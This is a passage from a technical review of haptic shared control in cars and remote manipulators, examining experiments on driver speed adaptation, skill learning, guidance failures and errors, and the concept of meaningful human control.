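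Crash records so far provide little evidence that steering support of this kind makes roads safer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied BMW and Nissan cars with partial automation, which combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control. It found no safety benefit beyond that of crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. These systems also control speed, so the study did not test guidance directly, but its result is a reason not to assume that better lane keeping means fewer crashes.

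### Better together than alone

Supporters of guidance often cite a simulator study by Mulder and colleagues (2012), in which the driver and the system steered better together than either did alone. According to de Winter and colleagues, the car's largest deviations on a gently curving road were smaller with a guided driver than with an unaided driver or with the guidance steering and nobody holding the wheel.

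The system alone was not hard to outperform. Its guidance used small forces, so when the driver let go, it kept the car on the road but steered rather poorly. In the same study, guidance too strong for most drivers to overrule steered better than a person. The result therefore shows that a driver can improve on weak guidance, but not that a driver would improve on a good automatic controller.

The evidence for guiding pedals is weaker still. De Winter and colleagues list a car-following experiment among the modest improvements, but in the figures they print, the time gap to the car ahead varied more with the guiding pedal (0.23 seconds) than without it (0.20 seconds). In another experiment they cite, following was also slightly less steady with guidance.

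### Faster work at a distance

Guidance has produced larger gains in remote manipulation. In *A Task-Specific Analysis of the Benefit of Haptic Shared Control During Telemanipulation*, Boessenkool, Abbink and colleagues had nine men move a spanner past three points, fit it over a bolt and turn the bolt. The men worked either directly or through a remote arm, with a tilted camera view. The guidance pulled the hand sideways toward a visible path but never along it, so the operators still had to move along the path themselves.

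| How the operator worked | Extra time compared with working directly | Time saved by guidance | Reduction in workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, with the spanner in hand | None | 1.43 s | 28% |
| Remotely, feeling the contact forces | 1.71 s | 2.17 s | 18% (not significant) |
| Remotely, without feeling them | 3.50 s | 3.43 s | 39% |

In an earlier analysis of the same task, the time saved was 20 to 32%. Guidance almost exactly made up for the loss of touch in the last row. This is useful to an engineer with a limited budget because an accurate sense of touch is hard to build into a remote arm.

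Deviation from the path fell by 38 to 56%, but some of that drop was inevitable because the guidance pulled toward the same path that the experimenters used to measure the error. The time saved is better evidence that the guidance helped, and people did not save it by pressing harder on the bolt.

A gain of this size could matter in a nuclear plant where operators repeat similar jobs for hours. However, the software needs the bolt's position, and much remote work takes place in unmapped surroundings. *Haptic shared control improves tele-operated task performance towards performance in direct control* (Boessenkool, 2011) also reports that all nine participants were mechanical engineering students who had never used a remote arm. Experienced operators might gain less.

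### Drivers use some of the help to go faster

In the narrow lane, continuous guidance raised the average speed by 7.6 km/h, from 105.7 to 113.3 km/h. Over the whole course, that saved the driver about half a minute, but a faster car also takes longer to stop. If a driver needs one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car would stop in about 83 metres from the lower speed and about 93 metres from the higher one. Where the slower car has stopped, the faster one would still be travelling at about 46 km/h.

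Melman and colleagues explain this behavioural adaptation as a trade-off between arriving sooner and staying safe. When driving becomes easier, people can go faster before it feels too difficult or risky. Similarly, Sagberg and colleagues found in 1996 that taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely than those without them.

The drivers in the simulator went faster with guidance, but they still reported less workload than without it and spent less than half as much time off the road. The higher speed did leave them less time to respond to anything the guidance could not handle.

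Most experiments on steering guidance cannot show this effect because the experimenters fix the speed, as Ghys and Huijsing did. Mars and colleagues let drivers choose their speed in an earlier study and found no significant difference in speed between a guided group and an unguided one. But drivers' speeds in Melman's experiment had a standard deviation of about 13 km/h. With that much variation, two separate groups would need about 45 drivers each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7.6 km/h. Melman and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same people in every condition.

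Their fading version multiplied the guiding torque by

(130 − v)/5

for speeds v between 125 and 130 km/h. At 127 km/h, for example, the driver received 60% of the usual torque. The average speed fell to within 1 km/h of unguided driving, while the gains in accuracy and workload remained. Drivers were also just as satisfied with this version as with continuous guidance.

The fading probably influenced drivers below 125 km/h too. Compared with continuous guidance, it cut the time above that speed by 18.5 percentage points and the average speed by 6.9 km/h. If the whole drop in average speed had come from that 18.5% of the time, drivers would have had to slow down by about 37 km/h during it, which is hardly plausible. The experimenters had explained each version in detail, so drivers may have kept well below a threshold they knew about, which a car owner who has not read the manual might not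 do.

The threshold also has to suit the road. Fading that starts at 125 km/h doesn't affect a driver doing 110 in an 80 km/h zone. And if a driver keeps speeding anyway, the system withdraws its help just when leaving the lane would do the most harm. De Winter suggests using a speed limiter instead, which avoids this problem but takes the choice away from the driver.

It is less clear whether the tolerance band prevented speeding. Melman and colleagues conclude that it did, because drivers were not significantly faster with the band than without guidance. But drivers were also not significantly slower with the band than with continuous guidance.

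### Attention and grip

A driver who is thinking about something else can hold the wheel the same way as one who is concentrating. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior*, had 18 people change lanes twice at 50 km/h. In half the runs, the drivers heard a number every three seconds and had to add it to the previous one. They drove without guidance, with fixed guidance, and with adaptive guidance that weakened as they gripped harder.

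| Measure | Driver | No guidance | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from lane centre after the first lane change | Attentive | 43 cm | 35 cm | 37 cm |
| | Distracted | 43 cm | 36 cm | 32 cm |
| Muscle activity, as a share of maximum grip | Attentive | 7.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| | Distracted | 6.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | Attentive | 44 | 43 | 41 |
| | Distracted | 71 | 68 | 66 |

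Guidance made the first lane change more accurate whether or not the driver was distracted, but it had no significant effect on accuracy after the second. The arithmetic used to distract drivers raised workload by about 28 points, and guidance lowered it by only 3 to 5. The overall effect of guidance on workload was not statistically significant, although Wang and colleagues say that it effectively reduced workload.

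Drivers preferred the adaptive guidance, but as in the group's 2020 experiment, they were mostly comparing strong guidance with weak guidance. The fixed guidance was at a quarter of full strength, while the adaptive guidance stayed at about 93%.

With fixed guidance, distracted drivers relaxed their grip slightly, by less than one percentage point. Wang and colleagues suggest that they were leaving more of the steering to the system. Distraction itself had no significant effect on grip, which matters more for judging whether a driver is in control. A sensor in the steering wheel would have had little chance of telling distracted drivers from attentive ones.

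Another study from the same laboratory tried to measure how far drivers rely on the wheel. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control*, modelled the driver's torque as a combination of what the driver sees and what the driver feels. Leaving out the delay in the muscles, their equation is

T_d = K_d·φ′ + K_n·(φ′ − φ) − K_h·T_g.

T_d is the driver's torque, and T_g is the torque from the guidance. φ is the steering wheel's current angle, and φ′ is the angle the driver wants, judging from one point on the road near the car and another further ahead. K_d sets how hard the driver steers toward φ′, and K_n sets how strongly the driver's arms resist being pushed away from it.

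The last term represents how the driver responds to the guidance. Adding T_g to both sides shows that a share of 1 − K_h of the motor's torque gets through to the wheel. If the motor applies 1 newton-metre, 0.2 gets through when K_h is 0.8, and 0.9 when K_h is 0.1.

The researchers fitted the model to 14 men driving at 60 km/h. It fit their driving less well with guidance (69% on average) than without it (76%). Men who let more of the guidance through also tended to apply less torque based on what they saw. The system guided them along the lane centre, where the experimenters had told them to drive, so they had little reason to resist.

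A manufacturer could estimate the same values from a car's torque records and see whether a driver relies on the system more over time. It could not tell from the estimate whether the driver had stopped watching the road, because a driver who watches carefully and agrees with the system can also let it do most of the steering.

### Conflict with correct guidance

A driver and a steering system can take the same safe path around a cyclist but start at different times. Suppose the system has detected the cyclist and will leave 1.5 metres of room, as the driver intends, but moves out one second earlier than the driver would. For that second, the driver holds the wheel straight against the motor, which is turning it left, although neither is making a mistake.

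Boessenkool and colleagues also saw operator and system work against each other in 9 to 14% of trials with the bolt and spanner, even though the intended path was on the screen. One was aiming for one part of the path while the other was aiming for the next. The operators noticed and resolved these conflicts quite quickly. A disagreement over which manoeuvre to make is harder to resolve. De Winter gives the example of software that begins to overtake when the driver is content to stay behind. Both choices may be safe, but a compromise between them would not be useful.

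To measure conflict, researchers usually record both torques and look for moments when they have opposite signs:

T_d·T_g < 0.

Researchers can report how long the conflict between driver and guidance lasted, how strong it was, or a combination of the two, and the choice can change the result. For example, one driver might push back with 0.3 newton-metres for 6 seconds of a 10-second bend, and another with 2 newton-metres for 0.9 seconds. The first is in conflict 60% of the time and the second 9%, but torque multiplied by time is 1.8 newton-metre-seconds for both. If the researchers ignore torques below 0.5 newton-metres, they will record no conflict for the first driver.

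Some threshold is still necessary because hands resting on a wheel resist its movement a little, and without a threshold even a driver who accepts the guidance would appear to be in conflict with it. A designer who compares two systems should use the same threshold in newton-metres for both and report the duration and strength of conflict separately.

People can still like guidance that occasionally conflicts with what they intend. Eight of the nine people who turned the bolt rated the guidance as helpful under every condition, and the average rating was about 2.5 on a scale from −4 to 4. But each trial lasted only seconds, whereas a car owner may feel the same unwanted pull on every journey.

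Drivers have been less positive about the systems on sale. De Winter and colleagues cite a study by Kidd and colleagues (2017) in which lane-keeping assistance received relatively low trust ratings, with discomfort as one explanation. Adaptive cruise control and warning systems generally scored higher. A 1996 study found that drivers disliked the counterforce of a guiding accelerator pedal. Because the trust ratings apply to particular products, we cannot tell from them whether the discomfort came from a correct force or a badly tuned one.

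Guidance that works well in the laboratory doesn't help drivers who switch it off. In Melman's experiment, guidance reduced time off the road from 7.2% to 3.4%. If people used it for only half of their driving, the figure would be 5.3%. It could be higher if they switched guidance off on the roads where they needed it most, as Lai and Carsten found drivers did with speed control. Manufacturers should therefore record where drivers switch guidance off as well as how often.

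### Learning a skill and keeping it

People learn to steer partly by noticing and correcting their own errors. Guidance makes the errors smaller and supplies part of the correction, so the learner gets less practice at noticing and correcting them. The guidance hypothesis in motor learning therefore predicts that people who practise with physical help will do well until the help is gone. De Winter and colleagues cite a review by Marchal-Crespo and colleagues, who found several studies in which guiding a movement did not help people learn it and may have held them back.

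De Winter applies this to drivers and suggests that guidance could damage skill more than traded control does, because the feel of the wheel keeps changing. Abbink expects the opposite, but neither has direct evidence. Studies of learning don't settle this either, since people learning a movement may respond differently from those who mastered it long ago.

In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether guidance that the system gradually withdrew could teach a difficult skill. They divided 48 people, with an average age of 23, into three groups. Everyone steered a simulated car around a racetrack while software controlled the speed. They drove eight laps without help, then 25 training laps, took a ten-minute break, and drove another eight laps without help.

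One group trained alone. A second had full help throughout, with the motor cancelling the drivers' own torque. They kept their hands on the wheel but had practically no influence on the car, so this was closer to watching a demonstration than to being guided. The third group began the same way, but the system gave control back to them in stages. It first stopped cancelling their torque, then reduced its own, and finally restored the natural feel of the road.

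The rate depended on the driver's score, which ran from 0 to 100 and combined lap time, staying on the track and finishing the lap. The software compared each score with a target of 90. After a score of 80 it proposed 8 points more help, and after a score of 95 it proposed 7.5 points less. It then adjusted the proposal toward a planned curve, so every driver's help declined over the session and ended before the last two training laps.

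| Training | Score before | Score after | Gain | Lap time after | Area driven outside the track after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 43.5 | 68.0 | 24.5 | 112.2 s | 64 m² |
| Full help | 39.2 | 63.4 | 24.2 | 111.9 s | 111 m² |
| Help that faded | 49.6 | 86.8 | 37.2 | 108.8 s | 19 m² |

The group with full help scored about 95 by the end of training, but only 63 when they drove alone. A trainer who looked only at the training scores would have chosen the least successful method. The group still improved almost exactly as much as the people who taught themselves, so full help did not slow learning. This fits the milder version of the guidance hypothesis, in which help adds nothing to learning.

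The group with fading help did best on every measure and completed all of its final laps. It already led the others by 6 to 10 points before training, although that difference was not statistically significant. Its advantage was 19 to 23 points in final scores, but about 13 points in improvement.

Other factors could explain those 13 points. The group with fading help had just practised with little or no assistance, while the group with full help had to deal with an unfamiliar wheel. Shen and colleagues also gave the fading group advice on how to steer at each stage. The self-taught group was still improving when training ended and might have caught up given more laps.

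The experiment supports withdrawing help when the aim is to teach, but ten minutes is also too short to show whether the drivers would still be better a month later. The experiment doesn't show what happens to an experienced driver whose guidance never fades, either. To find out, researchers would have to test drivers without guidance before they buy the car and again after months of use, and compare them with people who drove without guidance.

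### What changes over weeks and months

In Melman's experiment, people drove with each kind of guidance for about eight minutes after a familiarisation run. They knew someone was recording them, and they had nothing else to do. Owners, by contrast, use their cars when tired, bored or waiting for a message, and have time to find out how little attention the system requires.

Field studies of Volvo's Pilot Assist are especially relevant because the system requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and de Winter counts it as haptic shared control. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, people ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system than without it. This was true of all three groups, which drove with different versions of the software, and of both people who rarely used the system and people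 who used it often.

Some of this difference may arise because drivers can choose to switch the system on when the road is easy, and they might be more willing to pick up a phone there anyway. But an earlier study suggests that this is not the whole explanation. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers of the Volvo S90 became disengaged while using Pilot Assist, but were less likely to do so with adaptive cruise control alone than in manual driving. The added steering support seems to have made the difference. Holding a wheel that steers well may not keep a driver as involved as Abbink hopes.

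Melman's simulator drivers found steering with guidance much easier than steering without it, but de Winter cites a study outside the laboratory, by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, that linked Pilot Assist to a higher workload than manual driving. He attributes part of the increase to Pilot Assist's status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings, which Melman's drivers did not have.

Manufacturers also disagree on what should happen when the driver steers within the lane. Some systems keep centring the car, which IIHS calls cooperative steering, while others switch off. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 American owners of cars with partial automation between August 2023 and March 2024. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems stayed on, while the Tesla and General Motors systems switched off.

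Most owners in every group believed that their system stayed on when they steered. The survey suggests that many owners of cars whose system switches off do not know that it does. They could steer around a pothole and then expect help from a system that is no longer active. Supporters of switching off argue that it prevents mode confusion because the driver knows whether the person or the system is steering, but this depends on the driver knowing that the system switches off.

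Mueller and colleagues then showed owners videos of their make of car on a motorway. In one, the road was clear. In the others, the car passed a pickup truck with a trailer, which either stayed close to the lane line or first swerved in and out of its lane. Owners of cooperative systems were more likely to say they would steer toward the side of the lane in all three situations. When the truck was there, they were also 40 to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*.

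Most owners thought their system was cooperative, so their beliefs cannot easily explain the difference. Mueller offers a plausible explanation in comments published by eDriving. If the system switches off every time the driver steers, reactivating it becomes a nuisance, and drivers may learn from experience to leave the wheel alone.

Brand could also explain the difference between the groups. Each group included only two makes, and people who like to steer may prefer a Ford or a Nissan. Hands-free driving alone is an unlikely cause, because each group included one system that allows it and one that does not. The larger problem is that owners watched a video and said what they would do. People who say they would take the wheel beside a swerving trailer may not do so after an hour on the motorway.

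IIHS already favours cooperative steering in its ratings. Its *automation safeguards test and rating protocol* states that lane centring should encourage drivers to share the steering and should not switch off whenever they adjust the wheel. Drivers may welcome this, since respondents to a survey described in IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* appeared to prefer features that kept them engaged. The next step would be to record drivers' hands, eyes and steering in cars with and without cooperative steering for several months, starting on the day the owners collect them.

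## What operators do when the guidance is wrong

Drivers who have had good guidance expect it to continue, so an error usually surprises them. The right response depends on the kind of error. If the steering motor stops pulling just before a bend, the driver has to start turning the wheel. If it pulls toward a cyclist, the driver has to push back at once. Stiffening the arms helps resist the pull toward the cyclist, but it does not steer the car around the bend.

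| Error | What the operator feels | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance disappears | Often nothing at first, then a control that no longer moves by itself | Supply all of the input again |
| Guidance is slightly off | A small pull that feels much like normal guidance | Make a small correction by eye |
| Guidance leads toward a hazard | A clear pull the wrong way | Resist immediately |
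| Guidance is right about a goal that the operator does not share | A steady pull away from the intended course | Hold that course until the disagreement ends |

Sorting guidance errors by what the operator feels is more useful than sorting them by cause, because a single fault can produce several kinds of error. A camera blinded by low sun may lose the lane lines, and the guidance disappears. It may also place a line 20 cm from its true position, or mistake the edge of an exit for the edge of the lane. The driver does not know what has happened to the camera and can respond only to the wheel and the road.

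### Guidance that disappears

The most frequently cited evidence in favour of guidance is a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, described by de Winter and colleagues. A simulated sensor failure returned the steering to the driver without warning just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing control through a guiding wheel stayed in their lane, but all those who had been supervising automation started steering too late and went off the road.

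De Winter replies that such failures are rare, which affects how much the result matters but not whether it is true. The experiment is also limited because it shows that guided drivers coped better than supervisors, but not whether they coped as well as people who had been steering unaided.

Petermeijer and colleagues made that second comparison in the wide-road experiment from the previous section. Thirty-two people aged 23 to 38 drove a simulated 12-km road five times at a fixed 100 km/h. They drove once without guidance, once with continuous guidance, and once with that guidance at twice the strength. The other two runs used a tolerance band. One version pulled only when the software predicted that the car would be more than 50 cm from the lane centre a second later. The other started at the same threshold but kept pulling until the predicted error was below 10 cm.

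Near the end of each run, the guidance shut down 1.5 seconds before a right-hand bend. The drivers knew this might happen, but not when. The table gives the drivers' average maximum distance from the lane centre in that bend and in an identical bend earlier in the run.

| Support | Earlier bend, guidance working | Bend after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Band, pulling only beyond 50 cm | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
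| Band, pulling back to within 10 cm | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

Drivers strayed further after the guidance shut down when it had helped them more. Driving was significantly worse than unaided driving only after the double-strength version shut down, but the results in the whole column follow the same order. Wickens and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack hypothesis, because taller trees fall harder. De Winter and colleagues cite it when discussing automation that replaces the driver, and these results suggest it also applies to guidance.

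A short calculation shows how quickly a driver has to respond. If nobody turns the wheel, a car at speed v leaves the centre of a bend of radius R by about

y = v²·t²/(2R),

where t is the time since the bend began. At 100 km/h in this bend, which had a radius of 750 metres, y is 0.51·t². The car is 51 cm off after one second and 87 cm off after 1.3 seconds, when a car 1.8 metres wide would be about to cross the line. An average of 68 cm therefore suggests that most drivers were already steering within a second or so. Supervisors who need several seconds have no chance in such a bend, which fits what Flemisch and colleagues found.

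Petermeijer and colleagues argue that losing continuous guidance is less dangerous than never having it. After the shutdown, drivers with the stronger version of the guidance had an average minimum margin of 3.7 seconds before crossing the line, while unaided drivers came within 2.4 seconds at some point in the main part of the run. But the first figure covers 14 seconds and the second covers more than six minutes, which allows more time for a close call. In the same bend, unaided drivers kept a margin of 5.2 seconds, so the shutdown made people less safe. The guidance increased the margin while it worked, so whether it is worth having depends on how often it fails.

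The tolerance band caused no measurable trouble when it shut down, because drivers had been doing nearly all the steering themselves. With the simpler version, they were more than 50 cm from the centre only 2.8% of the time. For the same reason, most of them could not have noticed that the band had gone, whereas drivers usually realised that continuous guidance had stopped. The run ended less than a minute later, so the experiment could not test what happens when a driver relies on a band that is no longer there. Drivers liked the simpler band least, giving it a satisfaction score of about zero on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.65 for ordinary continuous guidance.

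Drivers also differed in how they responded to strong guidance, which the averages don't show. Some fought the double-strength motor and others almost let go of the wheel. Under both continuous versions, drivers who had applied more torque just before the shutdown tended to drift toward the inside of the bend in the next three seconds (correlations of 0.58 and 0.54), possibly because the motor no longer balanced their push. A car could use the torque on the wheel to estimate which drivers are likely to have trouble and fade out the guidance more slowly for them.

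### Guidance that is slightly off

A robot's stored model of its surroundings is never exactly right. Van Oosterhout (2012), in *Robustness of Haptic Shared Control Against Model Inaccuracies During Telemanipulation*, measured how wrong the model can be before guidance stops helping. Fourteen people aged 18 to 40 used a hand controller to move a simulated robot arm. They had to bring a welding tool to a pipe 30 mm across, slide it 14 cm inside with a clearance of 0.1 mm, and turn it 90 degrees.

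The guidance pulled the tool toward a stored path, which was correct in some runs and 7.5 or 17.5 mm too high or too low in others. The errors came in random order, and the operators could not see them because the only camera looked straight down. Each operator worked with both good and poor force feedback from the robot.

| Guidance | Time with good force feedback | Time with poor force feedback |
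|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 s | 17.7 s |
| Accurate | 10.9 s | 13.2 s |
| 7.5 mm too high | 11.8 s | 12.5 s |
| 7.5 mm too low | 13.8 s | 15.4 s |
| 17.5 mm too high | 14.2 s | 17.2 s |
| 17.5 mm too low | 19.6 s | 23.1 s |

People were significantly faster with accurate guidance, or with guidance that was 7.5 mm too high, than with no guidance, under both kinds of feedback. Guidance that was 17.5 mm too low made them significantly slower, but only with good feedback. With poor feedback, the difference was larger but not significant, because times varied so much.

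Van Oosterhout combines the high and low errors, because an engineer who found that a path was always too low would raise it. With the two combined, an error of 7.5 mm still leaves a saving of about a fifth, and an error of 17.5 mm leaves none. A straight line between these two results puts the break-even point at roughly 14 or 15 mm on average, and at about 11 mm when the path is too low. These estimates are rough because they rest on only two sizes of error, but they are close to the pipe's radius of 15 mm and more than a hundred times the clearance. Guidance seems to help as long as it still leads to the opening, even if it misses the exact centre.

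The wrong guidance did harm only when people slid the tool into the pipe. With good feedback, even the worst error shortened the time they needed to bring the tool against the pipe and align it, from 5.8 to 4.5 seconds, but sliding it in took 10.2 seconds instead of 5.1. The gripper held the tool below its centreline, so a downward pull tended to jam it. A designer could keep the guidance for the approach and weaken it once the tool enters the pipe, since the pipe itself then guides the tool.

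The guiding force helps explain why people coped with small errors. It grew by 300 newtons per metre of deviation, so a 7.5-mm error pulled the tool off-centre with 2.25 newtons and a 17.5-mm error with 5.25 newtons. Upward errors were more complicated because the system also supported the operator's arm with up to 9 newtons when the tool sank below the path. Van Oosterhout acknowledges that this may have influenced the results.

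A driver may follow a small error in the steering guidance and resist a large one. The two-spring formula shows how, using the guidance spring from the earlier example, with a stiffness of 5 newton-metres per radian, and a driver with relaxed arms who intends to go straight. If the recommended angle is wrong by 2°, the wheel turns 1.4°, about 70% of the error, and the torque on the driver's hands is only 0.05 newton-metres, which is easy to miss. If the angle is wrong by 20°, the wheel starts to turn toward 14° and the torque rises toward 0.5 newton-metres. The driver notices and stiffens, and with firm arms the wheel settles at 5°, a quarter of the error.

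An attentive driver will see the car drift and correct the small error anyway. The error hardly matters on an empty road, but it does next to a cyclist. If the driver means to leave 1.5 metres and the guidance path is 30 cm too far to the right, yielding to a pull that feels normal leaves only 1.2 metres. A road also doesn't correct the driver's position by blocking every other one, as the pipe did for the operators.

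The experiment also casts some doubt on how well people detect errors by touch. Van Oosterhout had expected poor force feedback to make inaccurate guidance harder to deal with, but the pattern was much the same with good and poor feedback. Better feedback from the robot apparently did not help operators recognise inaccurate guidance. In a pilot study, however, extra damping near the pipe, intended to prevent hard impacts, hid the errors more than it protected the tool, so van Oosterhout removed it.

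Although operators were faster with guidance, their average workload did not change significantly, and four of the 14 reported a higher workload with it under both kinds of feedback. Accurate and inaccurate guidance were mixed together, so these ratings cannot show how much of the effort went into dealing with errors.

### Guidance toward a hazard

An operator can easily feel the guidance pulling toward an obstacle, but may have little time to respond. Mulder and Abbink (2011), in *Correct and faulty driver support from shared haptic control during evasive maneuvers*, had people avoid obstacles in a driving simulator with guidance that worked and guidance that failed. The table shows how often they hit an obstacle that was 1.4 seconds away.

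| Arrangement | Obstacles hit |
|---|---|
| Driver alone | 21.2% |
| Driver with working guidance | 15.2% |
| Driver with failed guidance | 64.7% |
| Failed system steering by itself | 100% |

These figures support both sides of the debate about sharing control. The failed system would have hit every obstacle, but drivers avoided about a third of them by overruling it. Drivers without any guidance avoided almost four-fifths in the same situation, so a collision was about three times as likely with the failed system as with an ordinary steering wheel.

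The same figures show how reliable the guidance has to be. Guidance reduces collisions only if

r·15.2 + (1 − r)·64.7 < 21.2,

where r is the share of emergencies in which it works. This gives r > 88%. A system that failed in one emergency out of five would do more harm than good, even though its drivers could overrule it and sometimes did. Wrong pulls on a clear road, which the calculation leaves out, would raise the threshold.

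The threshold is less certain than it looks because the samples may have been small. The percentages are consistent with samples as small as 33 obstacles for unaided driving (7 collisions), 33 for working guidance (5 collisions), and 17 for failed guidance (11 collisions). With samples that small, the benefit of working guidance would be only two fewer collisions. The harm from failed guidance is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

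Mulder and Abbink found no significant change in the time spent in the opposite lane when the guidance failed, so drivers' main problem was turning too little or too late, rather than swinging too far across the road as they hurried to overrule a wrong pull. In the emergency-steering experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, drivers with weak guidance recovered from a wrong swerve more often than drivers with strong guidance. Both results support a low cap on the motor's torque. With a lower cap, drivers have the same amount of time but spend less of it overcoming the motor.

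More time would probably help, as on the obstacle course where drivers had four seconds. But 1.4 seconds is not an extreme case. A car at 50 km/h travels about 19 metres in that time, roughly the distance at which a cyclist might swerve around a parked van.

### Guidance toward a goal the operator does not share

A driver and an engineer would agree that the system was wrong in the cases described so far. They might disagree about a path that passes a parked car with half a metre to spare. The car would get past safely, but the driver may want more room in case a door opens.

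*Resolving Driver-Assistance Disagreements*, the test-track study described earlier, created this situation. Drivers preferred to push against a guiding wheel rather than take over and switch the automation off, though the paper does not report the size of the difference.

The preference is easy to understand, because a driver who has switched the automation off has to steer alone or remember to switch it back on. On a street with ten parked cars, that could mean ten take-overs. A driver with a guiding wheel has to push against it ten times, which is tiring in a different way. The preference might not hold on such a street, because it depends on how often and how long the driver disagrees with the guidance.

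Traded control does have one advantage when the driver disagrees with the guidance. After taking over, the driver meets no opposition, while a driver who shares control has to keep pushing against the guidance until the car has passed. Abbink and colleagues summarise an abstract steering task in which stronger guidance generally improved performance and reduced control effort, but raised workload when the person and the controller disagreed.

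The designer can reduce that drawback by treating a sustained push as information about the driver's goal. Abbink and colleagues describe a system by Tsoi and colleagues that could guide the driver toward more than one lane. The software moved its reference to the next lane when the surroundings allowed it and the driver pushed hard enough. This felt to the driver like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the turn indicator made the hill less steep. Drivers could change lanes comfortably and with little effort, and still had the benefits of guidance within each lane.

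The force a driver must apply to make the system change lanes is a compromise. If it is too low, a driver who leans on the wheel while reaching for a bag may trigger a lane change. If it is too high, the system keeps resisting drivers who have decided to change lanes. The method also works only if the software can represent the driver's goal. A driver who moves out by one metre for a cyclist wants neither the middle of this lane nor the middle of the next. Software limited to those two paths would first pull the car toward the bicycle and then, if the driver pushed harder, toward the far lane. A reference path that can shift sideways within the lane would suit this driver better.

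When the wheel pulls firmly away from where the driver wants to go, a disagreement about goals can feel exactly like guidance toward a hazard. This does not matter if the driver overrules the system either way, but it does if experience has taught the driver to give in. A driver who has learned that the wheel steers farther from parked cars than necessary, and that yielding does no harm, may also yield when it is pulling toward a hazard.

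### Hands on the wheel, attention elsewhere

Supporters of guidance expect drivers to catch errors because the hands feel an unexpected pull before the eyes find its cause. The claim about speed is well founded. Muscles can begin to resist a sudden movement before a person has decided to act, and the steering and pedal designs described earlier produced responses at least a tenth of a second sooner. At 100 km/h, a car travels nearly 3 metres in a tenth of a second.

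A driver who feels the steering wheel pull knows that the system is steering, but has to look at the road to find out whether it is right to do so. The driver's muscles respond quickly, and their response can be wrong. Stiffening the arms interferes with a good manoeuvre if the system is steering around a pedestrian the driver has not seen, while relaxing them allows a bad one if the system is steering toward the pedestrian. A driver who is watching the road can judge the pull quickly because it only confirms or contradicts what they already see, whereas a driver who is looking at a phone first has to look up and work out what is happening.

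An inattentive driver would therefore probably get different amounts of warning from the different errors. A strong pull toward a hazard gives some warning, but slightly wrong guidance feels normal. When guidance disappears on a straight road, the wheel is hardly moving anyway, so the driver may get no warning until the car does not follow the next bend. Touch is least useful in this last case, where Flemisch and colleagues found that guided drivers did much better than supervisors. It is more plausible that the guided drivers stayed on the road because they were already steering and watching than because they felt the failure.

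The advantage could therefore disappear if drivers kept their hands on the wheel but stopped paying attention, as Petermeijer warned. The drivers in his shutdown experiment could hardly have reached that state, because each drive lasted little more than seven minutes and they had to watch the screen to click a button whenever a red square appeared in the road scene. They also knew the guidance was unreliable. Their errors after the shutdown were probably smaller than those of an owner who has used the system for a year and is reading a message when it shuts down.

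Crash investigations show that a person at the controls can have every means of overruling an automated system and still not use them when it makes a mistake. According to de Winter and colleagues, American investigators named distraction and over-reliance as key causes of several fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber vehicles. In one of these, in Mountain View, California, in 2018, a partially automated car hit the crash cushion at the end of a barrier. De Winter points out that other factors also contributed, such as the poor condition of that cushion and, in other crashes, a lorry driver who failed to give way. These cars mostly steered themselves while a person supervised, so the crashes do not show how often drivers would miss similar errors in cars that only guide them.

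Designers should therefore not rely on the wheel alone to signal that guidance has stopped. A sound or vibration can alert the driver to a shutdown they cannot feel through the wheel, and the torque can fade over a second or two if the system can still determine which way to steer.

Learned systems make these choices harder, because the same model may be slightly off in one street and badly wrong in the next. If the system reduces its force when the model is uncertain, the driver loses guidance instead of possibly being pulled the wrong way. This is probably better for a driver who is watching the road. Drivers who lost their guidance before a bend strayed about 10 to 20 cm further than unaided drivers, while those whose guidance failed in front of an obstacle hit it about two times out of three. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but drivers can steer freely when guidance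 disappears, whereas they have to fight guidance that is wrong. Reducing the force helps little if the driver has looked away, because without a pull they have no reason to look up.

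## Testing whether the operator is really in control

A driver who looks up from a phone just as the wheel starts to pull toward a cyclist may steer away in time, but could as easily have looked up a second later. A designer who wants to know whether drivers are in control therefore needs a standard that covers more than the outcome, and a test that ordinary drivers can pass or fail.

### Meaningful human control

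The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it stood for the demand that people keep control of these machines and remain morally responsible for what they do. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, building on Fischer and Ravizza's account of free will.

- Tracking: the system, including the people who use it, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
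- Tracing: at least one person who designs or operates the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not humidity. A wheel that always pulls toward the lane centre doesn't respond to the cyclist. But tracking applies to the car and driver together, so the condition can still be met if the driver overrides the wheel and steers around the cyclist. Tracing fails if the driver doesn't know that the software doesn't respond to cyclists and none of its designers considered the consequences on the road.

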